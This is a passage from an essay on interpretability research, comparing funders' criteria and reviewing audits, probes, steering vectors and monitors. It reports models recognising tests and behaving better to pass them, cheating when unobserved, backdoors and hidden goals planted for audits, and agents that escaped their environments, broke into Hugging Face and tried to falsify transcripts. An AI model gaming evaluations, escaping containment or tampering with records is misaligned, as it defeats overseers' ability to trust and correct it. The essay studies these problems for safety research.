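The lack of a shared measure of progress was partly deliberate. The opening Circuits article, by Olah and colleagues, had described two proposals for judging interpretability research. People from machine learning tended to want a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with scores, while people who study how humans use computers wanted to ask users whether an explanation helped them. The Circuits group preferred to judge research as natural science does, by whether it makes claims about a network that an experiment could prove false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

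Olah told 80,000 Hours that a statement about a network should be judged by whether it was true rather than whether it was useful. He also distrusted single numbers, citing Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same averages and spread but look completely different on a graph. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's continuation of the series, argues similarly that people in a young field don't yet know which numbers to collect and can easily be misled by ones that don't mean what they seem to.

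Olah warned applicants that interpretability researchers can become "untethered" and describe things that don't correspond to anything in the model, which gave him another reason to care first about whether explanations are true. A user study wouldn't necessarily catch this mistake, because people can find a false explanation helpful.

These are good arguments against choosing one score too early, but they don't show that a funder can do without any. Correct descriptions of a hundred neurons might not help auditors find a dangerous fault, and the funder still has to decide whether to pay for a hundred more. Olah himself used a summary number when he described InceptionV1 as about 30% reverse engineered.

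A stricter measure was already available. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the 2019 post that they wanted an interpretable version of a network that could replace the original without changing its final accuracy. Christiano favoured much the same test, and the Circuits group had tried an early version of it on curve detectors.

Olah did ask for one new measure, an automatic way to quantify how polysemantic a network is without human judgement or assumptions about which features exist. This is hard because a program with no list of concepts must determine whether the images that activate a neuron belong together, while a person can see that cats and cars are different things. With such a measure, researchers could have answered another of his questions, whether networks become less polysemantic as they grow or when they are trained on more varied data.

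### Was it too early to worry about scale?

Olah wanted methods for larger models, but he asked only that a method should plausibly lead to complete understanding "with enough human effort", which could mean an enormous amount. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had around 12 million working features. If each took an hour to check, 1,000 people working 2,000 hours a year would need six years. Such an audit would satisfy Olah's condition, because the effort grows in proportion to the number of features, but it would finish long after the company had replaced the model.

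Christiano thought it was a mistake to worry about this in 2021. He wanted people to learn to explain small parts of a network by hand first and automate the steps later. He thought each part they understood would teach them about networks in general and might suggest a faster method. He also thought computing power was unlikely to be the main obstacle, because if it were, interpretability would be one of the easiest areas of machine learning and he would expect extremely rapid progress.

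He also said he would change his mind and want researchers to concentrate on scale if they had explained many small circuits, but the work was getting no easier and they were learning nothing general from it.

Filan was less hopeful in his review of the 2019 post, because the Circuits group inspected weights and neurons by hand and he did not expect that to scale. Olah saw automation as a good fallback but not his favourite option, partly because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves. He also worried that automation would combine immature ideas from alignment and interpretability, and that problems with either could make the whole approach fail.

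Later research supports Christiano on some points. Researchers did learn something general from small networks, and sparse autoencoders let them find features automatically in large models. But this method didn't come from automating the steps that people had used on curve detectors, and researchers still can't explain most of what a large model does. His argument is also about the order of the work, so someone can accept that researchers should understand small circuits first and still want to know what resources a finished audit would take.

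The lack of a deadline looks more serious now than it did in 2021. In the main call, Bergal and Beckstead thought it plausible that AI would do most productive work "later this century", which left room for decades of basic science. In *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy reported that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It also expected a new system to become the most capable several times that year, at intervals of weeks or months. An audit method now has to keep pace with those releases, which few people would have made a requirement of a grant programme in 2021.

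### What two later funders asked for

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered 21 research areas, seven of them under "model transparency". One of the areas it most wanted to fund was applying white-box methods to realistic tasks, such as changing a model's behaviour, finding inputs that make it misbehave, or removing dangerous knowledge. The funder explained that real-world applications of interpretability had "so far been limited", and that it knew of few cases where white-box methods outperformed black-box ones.

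Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) made the comparison a condition of eligibility in its detailed criteria. Applicants who wanted to apply white-box methods had to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for the task. Those who proposed to monitor a model's activations also had to compare their method with strong baselines. For instance, researchers with plenty of labelled examples should compare their probe with a model fine-tuned to do the same job. The probe did not have to outperform the baseline, because a weaker probe can still be useful if the two together beat the baseline alone.

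Open Philanthropy also offered money for benchmarks, saying that a lack of agreement about how to measure progress had long held the field back. Another area, estimating the probability of harmful outputs too rare to find by sampling, bears on the miss rate. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations, a tester who runs a million will almost certainly miss it.

The funder still supported Olah's approach and wanted people to fully reverse engineer small networks, provided they chose ones likely to teach something new. But it set a high bar for building more transparent models, one of Olah's smaller suggestions, because the idea's intellectual appeal had been "out of proportion to its tractability".

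Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, made a narrower call in 2026, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project. It asked for tools that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer them away from it, and wanted these tools to outperform methods without access to the weights. It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Olah had suggested a similar definition in 2021, and a stronger one in which the model aims to persuade someone of a falsehood. Schmidt Sciences also welcomed evidence that ordinary training consistently beats interpretability.

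| | Olah, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Not required | Required for applications of white-box methods | Detecting or reducing deception |
| Comparison with rival methods | Not required | Required for applications and for monitoring | Tools should beat methods without access to weights |
| Reverse engineering for its own sake | The main request | Welcome in small, informative networks | Out of scope |

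The later criteria are easier to check, but researchers need a task to compare two methods fairly, and to set one they usually have to name the problem in advance. Schmidt Sciences excluded "general-purpose auditing techniques" from its call, although general auditing was the purpose of Olah's. A funder that asks only for measurable results may therefore get better tools for known dangers but none for unknown ones.

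A blind test can reduce this conflict. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition in which one set of teams challenges another to find deceptive behaviours without knowing beforehand what they are. This is close to the auditing game of 2019. The surprises all fall within one category of problem, since everyone knows they are looking for deception.

Open Philanthropy's wording changed between 2021 and 2025, but the reasons are less certain. The funder's remark about limited applications suggests that four more years of results had made it more demanding, but doesn't show that it thought the 2021 criteria were wrong for their time. Black-box methods had also become much stronger, because people could now ask a capable language model to look for a problem. The staff had largely changed too. Open Philanthropy warned that its 2025 list leaned towards subjects its evaluators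 knew well, so other evaluators might have drawn up different criteria from the same evidence.

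## Has reading a model's internals caught problems that other methods miss?

Reading a model's internals has caught problems that other methods missed in a few cases. The clearest dates from 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests. Researchers then altered its activations to make it less able to recognise tests, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. But the methods behind the best findings are much less extensive than the reverse engineering Olah asked for, and simpler methods have often done as well or better on problems that people could name in advance. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from trying to explain whole networks.

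### Audits with planted problems

Marks and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, tried something like OpenAI's auditing game on language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model further to give it a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends tests like this one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) because they measure whether people understand a model's internals. The team also considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding hidden goals.

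An auditor in such a test can question the model, search its training data or examine its activations, so it is hard to know how much the internals contributed. If someone planted the goal by training on documents that describe it, a search of those documents might reveal it within minutes. That search wouldn't find the problems Olah cared about, because no document would describe a fault that nobody had thought of. A fair test of internals therefore has to deny auditors access to the training data.

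Anthropic's next tool passed a test of this kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turned a model's activations directly into English. They started from two copies of the model they wanted to study and trained them to do opposite jobs:

text = V(x)

x̂ = R(text)

Here x is a list of activations, V is the copy that describes it in words, and R is the copy that tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making R's reconstruction, x̂, close to x. Suppose the activations contain the information that a conversation looks artificial. If V leaves this out, x̂ will be further from x, so training pushes V to mention it.

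The researchers then gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents with the baseline tools and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is good evidence that activations alone can reveal a planted problem, although a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

However, the descriptions need checking because the training doesn't directly reward V for writing truthful or even readable text. A false description that led R to the right numbers would earn the same reward as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training in three Claude models. For example, they could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

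None of this recovers an algorithm. A description covers what a set of activations seems to contain, but not which weights produced the activations or what the model will do with them, both of which Olah wanted in 2021.

### Neurons again

Work closer to the 2021 call appeared in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, went back to studying single neurons, which most researchers had given up on because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. They argued that people had exaggerated this problem. Each neuron in a language model adds the same fixed vector, d, to the model's running activations, multiplied by however active the neuron is:

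contribution = activation × d

A neuron may activate for several reasons, but Shone and Dunlap found that it rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. They could therefore describe a neuron by the passages that activate it and by how its vector changes the output.

Researchers looked for hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with planted faults, including backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and some of the auditing methods worked from the weights. This combines two of Olah's requests, reading weights and comparing two models. However, it works only for faults that the further training introduced, because a fault already in the original model would show no difference.

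Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Developers usually test the model with exam questions, in this case about cybersecurity, and conclude that the knowledge is gone if its score falls. But most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

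This comes close to what Olah had hoped for. The models passed the ordinary test, but their internals suggested that the result was misleading. A persistent tester might also have recovered the knowledge by asking unusual questions, but would first have needed a reason to doubt the result.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2021 a model that passed its tests on purpose was a thought experiment. By 2025 it was a practical problem.

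When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove that recognition with a steering vector. The simplest way to make one is to give the model two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the activations:

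v = x(sounds like a test) − x(sounds real)

new activations = x − αv

The researchers subtracted the vector while the model took its tests, and misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The true rate may have been higher, because subtracting the vector only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested.

Another possible explanation is that altering the model's activations damaged it, making it misbehave for reasons that have nothing to do with tests. DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty with this kind of work. One way to check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length. If they raised misbehaviour just as much, the 8% would mean little.

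Even so, the score of zero had looked excellent, and Anthropic found a reason to distrust it by examining the model's internals. DeepMind's team doubted that better test data would solve the problem for long, because tests realistic enough to fool a capable model are very difficult to write.

Few white-box methods involve less reverse engineering than this one. The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite years of research on them. DeepMind's team points out that the method worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The method looks much more like the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended in 2025 than like the work in the Circuits articles.

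During the audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of the model's internals also showed cases where it represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed them. A description alone could be wrong, but the researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

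Anthropic has since made such checks routine. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

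This figure is less informative than it looks because Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, which is Cheema's main complaint. The audit is too optimistic if recognition makes the model behave better, but the 43% hardly matters if the model behaves the same either way. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was cruder, but it gave two rates of misbehaviour to compare.

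### What one added sentence found

An outsider measured such an effect in a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2, without using its internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

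| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model's behavior hardly changed, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing in an earlier experiment. But the difference is large, and anyone who could prompt the model could have found it.

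This supports Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 prediction that a company would sooner catch a deceptive model by prompting it than by examining its circuits. But prompting is limited here because it is harder to convince a model that it isn't being tested than to tell it that it is. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line, the 34% is too low. Steering is an attempt to measure how the model would behave without that suspicion.

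### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

The cases above are individual successes. To find out whether a method is generally useful, researchers need to compare it with a good alternative on the same task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison for sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 developing.

They chose a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. The alternative was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

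score = w · x + b

A score above some threshold means "harmful". The probe uses all of the model's activations at once, so nobody can easily tell what it has learned. The version based on a sparse autoencoder adds up only a few chosen features, each of which a person can inspect:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b

The researchers expected the second version to work better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe uses thousands of numbers, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier with only a few meaningful features would have fewer ways to do so.

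They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts given to a 9-billion-parameter Google model. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request and asked how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

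| Classifier | On familiar prompts | On unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| One feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. To look for the cause, Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so some of the information about harmful intent was probably in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

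Other comparisons had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described being "initially tricked" by good results that disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

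Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They did not think their own experiment justified this by itself, but they argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks where it outperforms other methods.

These results are weaker evidence about white-box methods in general, because the winning probe also reads the model's activations. The comparison also favoured the probe, because its designers knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples. Such examples don't exist for a problem that nobody has anticipated. DeepMind's team later concluded that sparse autoencoders are a powerful tool for finding unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. The purpose of Olah's text was to find unexpected things, which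 the comparison did not test.

However, there is only weak evidence that they outperform other methods on the task he did set. In one small unexpected discovery, the features helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in accidental ways, such as how often they ended in brackets, and they corrected this before the final comparison. But the researchers thought they could plausibly have found the differences by other means with more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods can do a similar job.

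### Catching misbehaviour as it happens

Probes take little compute to run, which makes them attractive for monitoring a model in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. But the finding fits DeepMind's, since reward hacking is also a known problem for which researchers can collect examples.

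A monitor has to be extremely accurate to be useful by itself. Suppose that 10 out of a million conversations involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 8 of them and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. A company could use the monitor to choose conversations for a closer look, but one alarm would hardly be enough reason to shut down a model.

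In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, they were trying to learn how to get away with cheating on the test. OpenAI reported that its existing monitor of written reasoning, a black-box method, would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running.

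The investigation afterwards is a better argument for reading a model's internals. Staff from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked into how to edit those transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications.

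Henry (2026) found in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own 51 pages. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either. Henry, who builds interpretability tools, reasonably saw this as a missed opportunity, but the tools might not have worked. In an essay Henry cites, DeepMind's team says that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over many steps in complex environments, and this incident involved all three.

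### What a clean result is worth

In April 2025, Dario Amodei called for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A month later Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that people should not expect too much from it. Nanda was optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment", but wrote that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

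A pass means little when an audit misses most faulty models, but a finding from the same audit can mean a lot. If m is again the share of misaligned models that a method misses, and a is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, then

odds of misalignment after a finding = odds before × (1 − m) / a

Suppose a method misses 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If 10% of models are misaligned, a finding raises the probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 82%. Finding nothing lowers it only to about 6%. Such a method could be very valuable to a company that acts on its findings but nearly useless for proving that a model is safe.

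Every success in this area so far has been in finding a problem. The steering vector showed that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading, and the neurons suggested that models still contained knowledge that was supposed to have been removed. Nobody has yet used a large model's internals to establish that it has no hidden problem.

Nanda did not expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable protection against AI far more capable than people. He thought interpretability could still help with earlier, less capable systems, and that this would justify investing in it.

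### DeepMind's change of direction

DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own included, and listed several obstacles:

- Superposition remains a problem, especially where one feature is spread over several layers.
- Models now work over long exchanges, choose words partly at random and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on much more than a single pass through the network.
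- Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret.
- Models designed to be readable are still far too expensive to replace the leading ones.

The team now starts from a practical goal and a task that can show whether a method helps. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and invents more complicated ones only when those fail. It changed its approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team improved how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any purpose. It believes it would have learned much faster by testing them on tasks from the start.

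That is evidence against Olah's decision to ask for understanding without a practical test. He would presumably reply that tasks narrow people's attention to known problems, and DeepMind's team accepts that tasks can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but fail against real deception. But the team points to Marks and colleagues' experiment as proof that a task can test understanding without telling the auditor what to find.

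DeepMind's researchers want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive in two to five. They acknowledge that someone confident of having much longer has less reason to share their urgency. They still regard reverse engineering as one bet among several and want people to judge it by what it achieves.

### Anthropic's change of direction

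A year later, the team most closely associated with Olah's approach made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together, which is very nearly the programme Olah set out in 2021. But over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

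Lindsey said the team increasingly needs interpretability for current models, to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

Black-box monitoring is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a serious difficulty for Segerie's proposal to rely on systems that reason in plain English, because people who read only the text will miss more if less of the reasoning appears there.

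AI systems have caused real incidents, including attacks on people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into such investigations. Investigating an incident is easier than the task Olah described, because the investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly when.

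The last reason concerns training. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Tests in those contexts will give reassuring results that don't hold elsewhere. Olah had raised the same worry about untested situations, and Lindsey's account draws on experience with a commercial model.

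The team now works on monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer treats a complete account of a model's mechanisms as the main route to safety, because such an account has proved difficult to produce. Translating activations into text has gone better, and tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use.

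Lindsey's team says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could become even less reliable if a company trained its models against them, as Christiano warned in 2021.
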